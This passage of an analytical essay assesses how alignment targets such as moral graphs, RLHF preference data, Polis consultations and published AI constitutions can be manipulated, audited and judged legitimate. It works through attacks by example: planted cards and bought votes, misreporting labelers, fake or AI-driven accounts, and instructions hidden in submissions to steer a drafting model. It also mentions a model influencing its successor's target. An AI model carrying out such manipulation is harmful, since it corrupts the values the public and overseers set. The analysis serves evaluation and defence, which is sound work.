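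They also point out that an AI system, not only a human, might manipulate a weak target through money, rhetoric or hacking. This makes their reliance on GPT-4 harder to accept. If a company used its newest model to run the interviews, that model would influence the target for its successor.

### Taking first place with one arrow

An attacker can also exploit PageRank, because a card can inherit its rank from a single card below it. In the earlier example about the boy who refuses Ritalin, card R (helping the child and the doctor decide together) ranked first, ahead of Q (listening to the child). P (following medical advice) and S (keeping the peace at school) had no arrows leading to them.

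Suppose the drug's manufacturer wants the model to favor staying on the medication. It arranges for a new card, X, about sticking with a treatment through the difficult weeks, and for one arrow from R to X. With five cards, each starts with 0.15/5 = 0.03:

rank(P) = rank(S) = 0.03

rank(Q) = 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.081

rank(R) = 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.081 ≈ 0.099

rank(X) = 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.099 ≈ 0.114

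After the numbers are rescaled to add up to 1, X has about 0.32 and R about 0.28. X is now the winning card, although nobody has compared it with P, Q or S.

The manufacturer wouldn't need many people. In the 2023 trial, an accepted arrow rested on at most about 15 votes on average. If honest participants approve a weak story 30% of the time, a group of 15 would pass it by majority about 5% of the time. If 5 of the 15 work for the manufacturer, the chance rises to about 62%. Eight of them, or 1.6% of the 500 participants, could pass it on their own. The manufacturer's people could also steer themselves toward the right story by describing a value close to the one on card X.

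An attacker still needs GPT-4 to propose the pair and the software not to merge X with an existing card, but could get around both obstacles by trying several versions of the card. A vote of eight to seven would also fail the stricter rule in the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier account, which requires that responses vary little.

An attacker can also remove a winner without adding a card. A false arrow from R to P creates a loop in which Q is wiser than P, R is wiser than Q, and P is wiser than R. If the organizers ignored every arrow in a loop, as in the 2023 trial, only the arrow from S to Q would remain, and Q would replace R as the winner.

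The weakness comes from the same feature that makes the moral graph attractive on scale. PageRank lets a value rise without being popular, which equally helps a few people with relevant experience and a few people with a stake in the result. Counting arrows instead would have kept Q ahead of X, but also ahead of R. Organizers could reduce the risk by assigning stories at random and requiring, say, 50 votes before an arrow counts. Either change would use up votes that could otherwise cover more pairs of cards.

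### Labelers who misreport

Economists call a procedure strategyproof if no participant can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want, whatever the other participants report. Training on pooled preference data doesn't have this property, because it ranks answers by Borda count, which is easy to manipulate. In the earlier example with three colors, red beat blue by 7 to 6. If two of the three people who like blue best pretend that red is their last choice, blue wins with 6 points to red's 5 and green's 4. A labeler can do the same by marking a good rival to their preferred answer as worse than a poor one.

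*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) examines what this does to a trained model. It assumes that every answer has a set of known features, and that an answer's value to a labeler is the sum of its feature scores, each multiplied by the weight the labeler gives that feature. Suppose one labeler cares only about caution and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on caution and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so a method that adds up everyone's weights trains the model to give A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like caution, the reported total for A falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first labeler's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.

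Two recent RLHF methods designed for labelers who disagree can be manipulated. For one of them, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single labeler can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Requiring a strategyproof method also limits how well the model can serve the labelers. In the worst case, such a method gives a group of *k* labelers at most 1/*k* of the benefit they would get from the best model, or 1% with a hundred labelers. The proof relies on a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that a voting rule nobody can manipulate either always follows the same voter or always chooses between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce a very bad result for the group.

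Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by making extra assumptions and using the median of the labelers' estimated weights on each feature. If five labelers have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on caution, the average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last labeler claims a weight of 1,000, the average jumps to 202 and the median stays at 3. The method is only approximately strategyproof because it estimates the weights from noisy comparisons, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeler makes more comparisons.

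The assumptions are demanding. The developer needs to know the features and have a model that can raise or lower each one independently, but the features of real answers don't vary independently. Adding a safety warning, for example, usually makes an answer longer. The developer also has to record who made each comparison and collect enough comparisons from every labeler to estimate that labeler's weights.

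Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that preferences are weighted sums of fixed features, but they set aside how to estimate those preferences. They find two kinds of rule that are exactly strategyproof. "Voting by issues" settles each question by which of two answers each person favors, not how strongly they favor it, so exaggerating has no effect. A "random dictatorship" draws one person, with odds fixed in advance, and follows that person's choice. Lying affects the result only when the liar is drawn, and then it can only make the result worse for them.

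Ordinary RLHF belongs to this family only if labelers always choose consistently. Someone who slightly prefers A might pick it in 60 out of 100 similar comparisons, and training treats the other 40 picks as a sign that the preference is weak. The labeler can gain influence by exaggerating the preference and picking A every time.

These rules can also harm a minority that feels strongly, like the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss under a random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large. The loss was limited in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, because the damaging pattern didn't arise.

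Strategyproofness does not protect against bribery. It guarantees that a labeler who cares only about how the model behaves has no reason to lie, but a bribed labeler also cares about the bribe. A briber's influence depends on the rule used to combine the labels. Under a random dictatorship with equal odds, bribing 5% of the labelers gives control of about 5% of the decisions. Under a median, it shifts the result on a feature from the honest labelers' median to about their 53rd percentile.

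The operator sets the odds or weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in the operator, and they add that companies already make the same choice, less visibly, when they decide whom to hire as labelers.

### Polis and automated participants

In a Polis consultation, blocking a statement is much easier than passing one, because the software multiplies together the support from each opinion group. The earlier example had two groups of 100 people and a cut-off of 0.723. The vague statement about caring for parents and children scored 0.80, and it would fall below the cut-off if 11 hostile accounts joined one of the groups and disagreed. The specific statement about backing the doctor scored 0.38, and passing it would take about 160 fake accounts agreeing in the doubtful group. Those accounts would outnumber the real members and probably change how the software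 draws the groups, whereas 11 accounts could go unnoticed by voting with the rest of the group on the other statements.

The order in which people arrive matters too. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyzes data from 119 Polis consultations and uses the source code to work out how the software chooses the next statement to show. The chance that a statement appears rises with the square of its share of agreement, among other factors. If five accounts arrive first and disagree with a statement, it is about 36 times less likely to appear than a similar one with five early agreements, and few people might see it again. This attack would have failed between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug made the software ignore the votes and give every statement the same chance.

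Polis makes it easy to take part and by default recognizes participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies may count as a new person. Gelauff excluded 2 of the 271 consultations he collected because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. That small share may understate manipulation, because he was cleaning a dataset rather than looking for manipulation, and the exported votes are anonymous.

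The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis*, a help page for organizers, says that there are several ways to game the system and that many would be trivial to detect in the data. It doesn't describe them, to avoid encouraging an arms race. The page also says that a large turnout from one camp isn't gaming, because organizers learn what that camp thinks. This is reasonable when the aim is to map opinion, but when the aim is to list principles for a model, a large turnout can remove a statement from the list.

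The claim about detection is less reassuring than it was a few years ago. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of AI agents can imitate people closely enough to escape detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which coordinated influence passes through real users, so checking that every account belongs to a human wouldn't stop it. Both papers are about online public debate, and neither establishes how often such manipulation happens in consultations. But an agent can pass as a person more easily in Polis than on social media, because it can vote without writing anything. Where a language model drafts the group's conclusions, participants can also try to steer it with instructions hidden in their submissions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulates this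 attack in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from a British experiment.

Collective Constitutional AI and the 2023 moral graph trial avoided much of this by recruiting a panel instead of publishing a link. An attacker would have had to get accounts onto the panel. But a real panel member can still let a chatbot answer for them, and a chatbot could probably complete the moral graph interview easily.

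The organizer of a Polis consultation, called the convener, can influence the result without fake accounts. Gelauff found that a typical convener wrote 23 statements before opening the consultation. In the consultations he could classify, moderators rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted, and participants didn't find out whether theirs had been accepted. Large consultations account for much of that figure, and the typical rate was 14% to 30%.

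Moderators seem to have removed unclear or irrelevant statements more than unpopular ones. When rejected statements had already received votes, people had passed on them more often than on comparable statements but hadn't disagreed with them significantly more. However, in about half of the consultations, a statement appeared only after a moderator had approved it, so a convener could suppress an idea before anyone voted on it.

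### Control by the writers of a constitution

A definition of robustness that covers only third parties' influence on the target leaves out the writers, who are also interested parties. Under that definition, a constitution that a few company employees write in private could score well, because there are no voters to bribe and no poll for outsiders to flood. But the company sells the model, and it might benefit from a sentence about how the model should discuss regulation or a competitor's product.

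Klingefjord and colleagues observe that fine-tuning teams at large companies currently shape alignment targets, and that the companies are uneasy about it, though their unease doesn't constrain anyone. An outsider with enough leverage, such as a government or a major investor, needs to convince only a few people. One employee with permission to edit the target document can make a change that would take 8 participants in a moral graph or 11 accounts in a Polis group, and can do so for every topic at once.

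Publishing the document helps expose manipulation, because journalists and competitors can compare versions and question new sentences. But it doesn't reveal changes outside the text. A company could leave its constitution unchanged and replace the model that applies it during training, and the new model might interpret "harmless" or "fair" differently.

Developers keep much of their control over the target even when they consult the public first. In Collective Constitutional AI, researchers still filtered and reworded the public's statements, and in the moral graph experiment, researchers still chose the questions and wrote the interviewer's prompts. There is no sign that either team used these choices to favor an outcome, but the experiments weren't designed to show how much the choices affected the target. An evaluator could find out by giving the same raw submissions to two independent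 teams and comparing the targets they produce.

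## Legitimacy: whether the people affected accept the target and have reason to

A company could block every attempt at manipulation and still train on a target that the public rejects. Klingefjord and colleagues expect that targets will eventually be judged in one of two ways. Companies may judge them like any other product, by profit, legal liability and customer satisfaction. Or a public process may judge them, in which case the people the model affects will have to recognize and endorse the target's values.

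### Input, output and what happens between them

The division of legitimacy into input and output goes back to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who asked why citizens should accept decisions from institutions they hardly control, such as those of the European Union. They might accept a decision because they took part in it, usually through elections (input legitimacy), or because it solves their problems (output legitimacy). For example, an elected government has input legitimacy even if it governs badly, and a central bank has output legitimacy if it keeps prices stable, although nobody votes for its governors.

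Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy to input and output legitimacy. It depends on whether officials are open about how they turn input into output and answer for it. Klingefjord and colleagues cite her but use only input and output legitimacy. Throughput matters a good deal for alignment targets because much happens between a vote and a trained model. In Collective Constitutional AI, researchers removed, merged and reworded the public's statements. A participant could approve of the question and the finished chatbot without knowing about these changes.

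Jürgen Habermas set a more demanding test, under which a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. An opinion poll can't establish this, since it records what people think before they have heard each other's reasons. The moral graph comes a little closer, because each story gives a reason for moving from one value to another. But participants can't question the story or talk to the person whose value it describes.

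### Approval that rests on a mistake

Klingefjord and colleagues define input legitimacy by what participants *believe* about a process. Sociologists since Max Weber have often studied legitimacy this way, by asking which rulers people accept. Surveys can measure these beliefs, but the beliefs can be wrong. Suppose a company invites 1,000 people to vote on principles, thanks them, and then trains on a draft its staff had already written. Most of the 1,000 may report that they felt heard. A careful consultation can also fail to win trust because people dislike the company behind it.

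The 2023 trial includes a small example of this. One woman accepted the card "Religious Adherence" for Christian users only, after the chatbot wrongly told her that her card wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. If she said afterwards that the process represented her, her answer rested partly on that mistake.

An evaluator can check for such mistakes by asking participants twice whether they approve, once right after the process and again after telling them who chose the questions, which submissions the moderators dropped and what the company will do with the result. If approval falls sharply, participants had approved of something other than the real process. The evaluator should also give the same facts to people who didn't take part and ask them too, because they make up nearly everyone the model will affect.

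### The survey after the 2023 trial

Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants once to rate their agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. They asked separately about the place of each participant's card in the graph and about the merging of similar cards.

| What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The process represented them well | 89.1% |
| Their card had a fair place in the finished graph | 89% |
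| The shared card that replaced their own represented them well | 95% |
| They gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The last two figures are unusual for an online survey, and Klingefjord and colleagues see them as a sign that people learned from each other while deciding, as deliberative democracy promises. But the participants never met and saw one another's values only on cards and in stories worded by GPT-4, so some of the respect may have been a response to the wording.

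The researchers argue that direct voting has no equivalent of the second figure because its result shows only the winning votes. In a moral graph, a person whose value lost can still find it and see what others thought wiser. This is an advantage, since a process's legitimacy depends mainly on the people who lose. But the researchers showed each participant their card between a less wise card and a wiser one, which makes losing look mild. Whether a card has a fair place in the graph is also an easier question than whether ChatGPT should follow someone else's card when it answers a pregnant girl.

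The researchers compared these answers with those from their two Polis consultations, each of which used an equivalent representative sample of 300 people. One consultation repeated the question from Collective Constitutional AI and started with 25 of that project's seed statements. The other was about abortion and started with 25 opening messages that participants in the moral graph trial had typed to the chatbot.

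Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question that the researchers considered relevant. They chart the comparison but give exact percentages in the text only for their own method. With samples of 500 and 300, chance can produce a gap of six or seven points on a single question, so a narrow lead would mean little.

### What the comparison leaves open

People in the moral graph trial typically spent 15 minutes on it, much of that with a chatbot that asked about their lives and wrote a thoughtful card about what they cared about, while Polis participants clicked agree, disagree or pass on statements written by strangers. Most people would probably feel better represented after the interview, even if the organizers never used the card. So the survey can't separate the effect of the moral graph from the effect of a pleasant conversation.

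Other differences favored the interview too. Its participants chose one of three questions, while people in the second Polis group had to discuss abortion. That group also began with the raw opening messages, which the interview is designed to get past. Those messages may well have included slogans that half the readers found offensive.

A fairer experiment would give everyone the same interview and the same choice of question. Half the participants would then judge stories, as in the trial, and the other half would vote on the finished cards as if they were Polis statements. Each group would see and rate the target it had produced. Any remaining gap in approval would come from how the methods reconcile values, which is what a moral graph adds to the interviews.

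Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. They didn't ask whether participants thought the organizers had consulted an appropriate group, which is half of their definition of input legitimacy. For output legitimacy, they collected opinions only about the graph, not about how a model trained on it behaves or affects society. Because of cost, they recruited only Americans, and they don't know how the process would work in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates.

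They also expect some conflicts that no wiser value can settle, because one side can win only if the other loses. For these they suggest either voting or splitting the target into separate personalized models. Personalized models would suit a dispute about how a chatbot should talk to its own user, but not a dispute about third parties. The participant who believed that the unborn child has a soul would hardly accept an arrangement in which the model told other users something else.

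So the survey supports only the fairly narrow claim that Americans who went through the interview liked it better than other Americans liked voting on Polis. It provides little evidence about the public, who will encounter the model without having been interviewed.

### Who wrote the public's constitution

Collective Constitutional AI went further than the moral graph trial by producing a model that people could use. Its 1,002 participants were also Americans, and the survey company's tools didn't allow Huang and colleagues to match them to the population by race.

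Screening for familiarity with generative AI made the sample even less representative. Participants had to report discussing generative AI with family or friends in the past month and reading a news article about it in the past four months. The team added this filter because pilots without it attracted spam. They reasoned that it wouldn't bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But by that figure, about four in ten adults couldn't have qualified, and not all of the rest had discussed it with family or friends. People who have never talked about chatbots can still be affected by them, for instance when an employer uses one to sort job applications.

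Participants had more of a say than in an ordinary poll. The team told them in the instructions that it would use the rules to direct a chatbot's behavior and that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The team supplied 21 statements to start with and deliberately included some that opposed each other, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

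Short labels summarizing the public's constitution overlapped by roughly 50% with those for Anthropic's. Some of the overlap came from the team, since seven of the 21 opening statements drew on Anthropic's principles, though the team thinks the opening statements made little difference among 275 statements. The public put more weight on objectivity and impartiality than Anthropic did, and asked for answers that people with disabilities could use easily. More than half of the public's principles described behavior to encourage, while Anthropic's mostly described behavior to avoid.

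Huang and colleagues were struck by how little the participants disagreed. They measured polarization as 1 minus the gap between the share of people agreeing with a statement and the share disagreeing, so an even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The median statement scored 0.25, which means about 88% on one side and 12% on the other if nobody chose to pass. They argue that this low polarization makes it less likely that some subgroup will reject the principles.

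That inference is weaker than the numbers make it look. Huang and colleagues note that people can share a principle and disagree about how to apply it, so people who all agree that an AI should be fair may still disagree about what is fair. The researchers also chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for any group. Those are respectable reasons, but readers can't tell from the paper whether, say, older or poorer participants accepted the result as readily as others.

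### How the public's model compared

The two trained models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. Huang and colleagues also had paid raters chat with two models at once and pick the better reply, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. They converted the picks into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On helpfulness the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 8 and the public's model 6, a difference well within the margin of error. On harmlessness the scores were 22 and 0, which is only just statistically significant. A 22-point lead means that raters would prefer the leading model about 53% of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better.)

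Another test compared the models' answers with American opinion surveys. The public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the other model's across the political spectrum, from very conservative to very liberal. The team thinks this is because the public's model more often declined to give a political opinion, following its principles about impartiality.

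This probably isn't a failure of representation, though it looks like one. People can want a chatbot that stays out of politics without wanting it to share their politics, just as they can want an impartial judge. An evaluator who scores legitimacy by how closely a model's opinions match the public's would mark this model down for doing what the public asked.

The models also differed in tone. When a user complained about a shopper with too many items in the express lane, the public's model suggested assuming good intentions, while the other responded that judging the shopper's behavior would not be constructive.

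The raters came from a commercial labeling company, not from the 1,002 people who had produced the constitution. Huang and colleagues describe no step in which those people saw the final list of principles or talked to the model. The easiest test of output legitimacy would have been to show participants pairs of replies, without saying which model wrote which, and ask which reply was closer to what they had wanted. In its ethics statement, however, the team treats invoking democratic legitimacy or the public will as a serious responsibility, and warns against taking its participants' input for the will of the American public.

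### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI later ran a consultation more closely tied to a document that governs real products. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, all of whom had to be able to read English. OpenAI had already run pilot studies of similar size, which it mentions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

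Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best reply, and ranked four answers to each. One answer came from GPT-4o, and the researchers generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which participants hadn't read.

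People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that its ranking model had earlier training on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without the document. Ranking the answers again without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to it.

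The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher caught things that the automated method missed, such as the importance participants attached to indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation.

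OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and setting some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company says a change is less likely to pass the higher it would sit in the order of authority. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that override all the others. Xie and colleagues found that nearly half the rules in the August 2026 release were at this top level.

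A sensible argument for this is that participants ranked the replies to one prompt at a time, without considering what a general rule would do across millions of conversations. Somebody might use a permissive rule about political content for mass persuasion, for example. But the company decides when that argument applies, and it can apply it to almost any rule. It could have tested whether participants agreed by reconvening some of them, explaining the risks and asking again.

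OpenAI acknowledges these problems. It didn't check its final proposals with the participants, and it says that an updating process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. It worked only on preferences the crowd shared and left disagreements for later research. It published the data, so outsiders can check whether the changes follow from the rankings. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in further public feedback of this kind.

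### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Anthropic took part in the best-known experiment with a public constitution, but the credits for its next constitution mention no public consultation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors as authors, and thanks external reviewers. Experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training and says its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. The constitution covers the general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

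*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the *California Law Review*, objects that the constitution is explicit that Anthropic decides. More fundamentally, it objects that a very thorough document seems to settle questions that should stay open to public debate, such as whether AI should identify bombing targets. The essay would leave that question to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics.

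The example is persuasive, but a shorter constitution would not hand the question to a legislature. Employees would still have chosen how the model behaves, and legislators would have less on paper to object to. The essay's point about appearances is stronger, since readers may mistake a long, careful, published document for a public decision even though they had no part in it.

People can't endorse values in a document they can't follow. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that Anthropic assumed, without explaining why, that people wouldn't want to study the details. If the company thought its text was inaccessible to the public, he says, it should have written a version that suited them.

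The constitution also has a gap in what Schmidt would call throughput. Zvi notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it doesn't specify who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve a change. He doesn't want amendments to be difficult yet, because he regards the text as an early draft on extremely hard questions. But the company could still revise it as often as it likes if it had a rule about who approves edits and promised to publish its reasons.

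Speaking only for himself, Carlsmith (2026), one of the constitution's two lead authors, said in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, given at Yale Law School, that documents of this kind might in future be subject to official democratic processes as well as informal scrutiny. Judges in constitutional democracies already work under a similar arrangement. Caputo, who compares AI models to judges, notes that giving any decision-maker power risks decisions against the public's wishes. Judges' rulings are easier to accept because an elected body wrote most of the laws they apply, whereas no elected body stands behind a company's constitution.

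### Grading how democratic a process is

All these exercises involve the public in some way, and a company could call any of them democratic. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a six-level scale that would make such claims easier to check. They see Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums as first steps, and argue that democratic processes are most valuable for decisions that affect all of society. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory, lists the levels.

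| Level | Who has the power | What it would mean for a company's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organization decides alone | Staff write it, with any advisers they choose |
| 1 | A democratic process informs the decision | Staff consult the public and then decide |
| 2 | A democratic process produces a complete decision, which the organization can veto | The public's text is ready to use, and the company may refuse it |
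| 3 | The democratic decision is binding | The company has to adopt the public's text |
| 4 | Set conditions automatically start a binding process | A planned change to certain rules forces a vote |
| 5 | The public also governs the process itself, with checks and balances | The public decides how and when votes happen |

Anthropic's 2026 constitution belongs at level 0, since expert advice is not a democratic process. OpenAI's consultation is clearly at level 1. Collective Constitutional AI came near level 2 within its experiment, because a fixed voting rule produced a complete constitution and the team trained a model on it. But the team edited the text, and Anthropic had no obligation to use the result in its products. None of these processes reached level 3.

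The moral graph trial is hard to assign to a level because no company had agreed to act on the graph. Legitimacy depends on what a company commits to as well as on the target itself. A company that commissioned an excellent moral graph and ignored it would be at level 0, while one that bound itself to a public vote on a crude list of principles would reach level 3.

A high level doesn't guarantee legitimacy either. A binding vote by 300 Americans about a chatbot used in Nigeria would meet the definition of level 3 but give Nigerians no reason to accept the result. An evaluator needs to ask separately who had a vote, what they knew and whether the outcome was any good. The scale is most useful for identifying when a company describes a consultation as if it were a decision.

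### Labelers as a constituency

RLHF labelers have more direct influence on a model than anyone who votes in a Polis consultation, because training uses their choices with little editing. But they are a poor stand-in for the people the model affects. Klingefjord and colleagues object that labelers are few, are paid and work under instructions.

The instructions labelers receive matter more than the fact that they are paid. Many countries pay jurors, and the participants in the moral graph trial were recruited through a paid research service. But a labeler who applies a company's policy on medical advice may privately think the policy is wrong, just as an exam marker may disagree with the marking scheme. If the company checks the labeler's work against the policy and drops people who depart from it, it removes the disagreement that a consultation is supposed to collect, and the thousands of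 labels that remain reflect the company's own view.

The number of labelers is therefore a misleading measure of how widely a company has consulted. Hiring 10,000 people in 50 countries to apply one policy gives the policy no more input legitimacy than hiring 100 would.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise shows that preference data don't have to come from this arrangement. Participants from many countries ranked model answers by their own preferences, which produced the kind of data RLHF usually uses. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, so 1,000 people who each ranked ten sets would supply 60,000 comparisons, enough to influence a reward model. A company could use such a panel for contested subjects and keep trained labelers for tasks such as checking code, where hardly anyone expects a vote.

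A representative panel would solve only half the problem, because a reward model that pools everyone's choices can settle disagreements in ways that a minority never accepted. People in that minority would also find it hard to learn that this had happened. A participant who loses in a moral graph can look for their card, and a voter who loses in Polis can see the score, but a labeler's choices are mixed into the training data, where their effect is hard to trace.

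The best case for RLHF's legitimacy rests on its output. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots trained partly with RLHF, and many are satisfied enough to keep using them. That is some evidence of output legitimacy, and it comes from real behavior, which the moral graph trial did not test. But it counts only users. If a chatbot's persuasion distorts an election, voters who don't use the chatbot are also affected, and they can't object by closing an account.

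## Auditability: whether the target and its influence on the model can be inspected

Klingefjord and colleagues call an alignment target auditable if people can find out why a model answered as it did and who decided that it should answer that way. If a chatbot's persuasion distorts an election, for example, a voter who never used it will want to know both. The authors compare the ideal to a court, whose rulings cite earlier cases and the law, and they want any user to be able to trace a model's answer back to the public process behind it.

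Auditing an alignment target takes two tests. A provenance test checks whether each part of the target can be traced to the people who supplied it, and an influence test checks whether a model's answer can be traced to the part of the target that produced it. A target can pass one and fail the other. For example, a company could keep perfect records of where its principles came from and still train a model that ignores them.

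To test provenance, an auditor would:

1. Pick twenty parts of the target at random (cards, principles or comparisons) and look for a record of who supplied each.
2. Compare the original words with the final text and list every step where a person or a model changed, merged or ranked them.
3. Repeat each step that a model carried out, several times and with a different model, and count how often the result changes.
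4. Pick twenty original submissions at random and follow them forward to see which disappeared, and why.
5. Show contributors the final text and ask whether it still expresses what they meant.

Auditors can easily forget to trace submissions forward to the finished target as well as tracing the target back to submissions. Working backward can reveal a principle that nobody submitted, but it would miss a submission that somebody discarded.

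To test influence, the auditor would:

1. Collect a sample of the model's answers and write down which parts of the target apply to each, before reading any explanation the model gives.
2. Check whether the answers comply with those parts.
3. Remove or reverse one part and produce the answers again, retraining the model if developers used that part in training.
4. Count how often the answers change in the expected direction.

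Most published studies check only whether a model complies with its target. But a model trained on mostly polite text may comply with a principle about politeness even if that principle had no effect on it.

### From an interview to a ranked value

Klingefjord and colleagues say that anyone can trace each winning value in the moral graph back to individual participants. They give each of the other five criteria its own section of evidence but support this claim in a single paragraph. They did make an audit easier by putting the finished graph on a website and their prompts in an open repository. The table shows the steps a value goes through in the procedure and marks where a language model's judgment affects it.

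| Link | What happens | Does it depend on a model's judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | GPT-4 asks questions until it can state a value with confidence | Yes |
| Card | A separate prompt turns the conversation into a card | Yes, though the participant can ask for changes |
| Merging | Software looks for an equivalent card and may show that one instead | Yes, though the participant rates the fit |
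| Pairing | A model writes the context phrase and suggests which cards to compare | Yes |
| Story | GPT-4 describes someone moving from one value to the other | Yes |
| Vote | Participants answer yes, no or not sure | No |
| Ranking | PageRank orders the cards | No |

Anyone with the data can recount the votes and rerun PageRank. For the other steps, an auditor can read what the model produced but can't see why it produced that. This matters most for pairing. If the graph has no arrow between two cards, participants may have rejected the story, or GPT-4 may never have proposed the pair. The finished graph is the same in both cases, so the auditor needs the full list of pairs that the model considered.

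An auditor also has to read the transcripts, not just confirm that they exist. The card "Religious Adherence" is linked to a real participant, so it would pass a quick check, but only the transcript shows that she accepted it for Christian users alone.

### Merging duplicate cards

Merging changes more cards than any other step after the interview. Nearly all 500 participants in the 2023 trial arrived at a card, but only 85 cards remained after merging, so the software replaced about 400 people's cards with cards from other people's interviews.

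Before showing participants their own card, the software looks for a card in the pool that expresses the same value. It compares only the cards' lists of things to attend to, ignoring titles and summaries, and a language model then decides whether any card matches.

The model has to apply four conditions. Both cards must direct attention to exactly the same things and be about equally detailed. The author of one card must also feel that the other card fully captures what they care about, and both authors must be willing to treat any difference as an oversight. An outsider can check the first two conditions by reading the cards. The last two are predictions about how the authors would react, which the model makes without asking them.

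When the researchers later asked participants, 95% said the shared card represented them well. If that rate holds for all 400 or so replaced cards, about 20 people did not feel well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues expect that further adjustments could raise the 95% to 99%.

But people can be content with a shared card that leaves out something important to them, especially if they never saw the card written for them. A parent whose own card mentioned a child's side effects might happily accept a shared card about listening to children. A stricter check would show each participant both cards and ask what is missing from the shared one.

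The order in which people arrive also matters. The pool starts empty, so the first person to express a value sets the wording for everyone who shares it. Suppose card Y is close enough to merge with either X or Z, but X and Z are too different to merge with each other. If Y is submitted first, all three people end up with card Y. If X and Z are submitted first, the graph keeps two cards. Votes then go to different cards, which can change the ranking. An auditor could shuffle the original cards and rerun the merging step a hundred times to see how often the winning values change.

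### Recovering reasons from preference data

A company that logs its RLHF labelers' work can look up who made each comparison, when, and under which instructions. The log usually doesn't include the reason for the choice, so an auditor can't tell from it which values the labeler was applying. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that a choice may also reflect implicit values that nobody noticed.

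Researchers have tried to recover the reasons for labelers' choices afterwards. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method in which a language model reads some of the comparisons and proposes principles that would explain them, such as a preference for shorter answers. Software groups similar proposals, tests how well each one helps a language model reproduce the labelers' choices, and keeps those that do best. These form a short constitution, whose accuracy is the share of the original choices that a model reproduces when following it.

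Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the method on three public datasets with six combinations of models. Constitutions of 30 principles reproduced 64.5% of choices the method had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Discarding weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones using examples where they had failed raised accuracy only to 65.5%. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic because people disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, but a constitution that gets about a third of choices wrong is still a poor substitute for the labelers' reasons.

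Accuracy doesn't show whether the principles are the right ones either. Clifford and colleagues found that different search procedures produced constitutions that did equally well but differed substantially in content. Suppose labelers liked answers that cited sources. Such answers also tend to be longer, so a principle favoring length would predict many of the same choices. An auditor who read that principle would wrongly conclude that the labelers cared about length.

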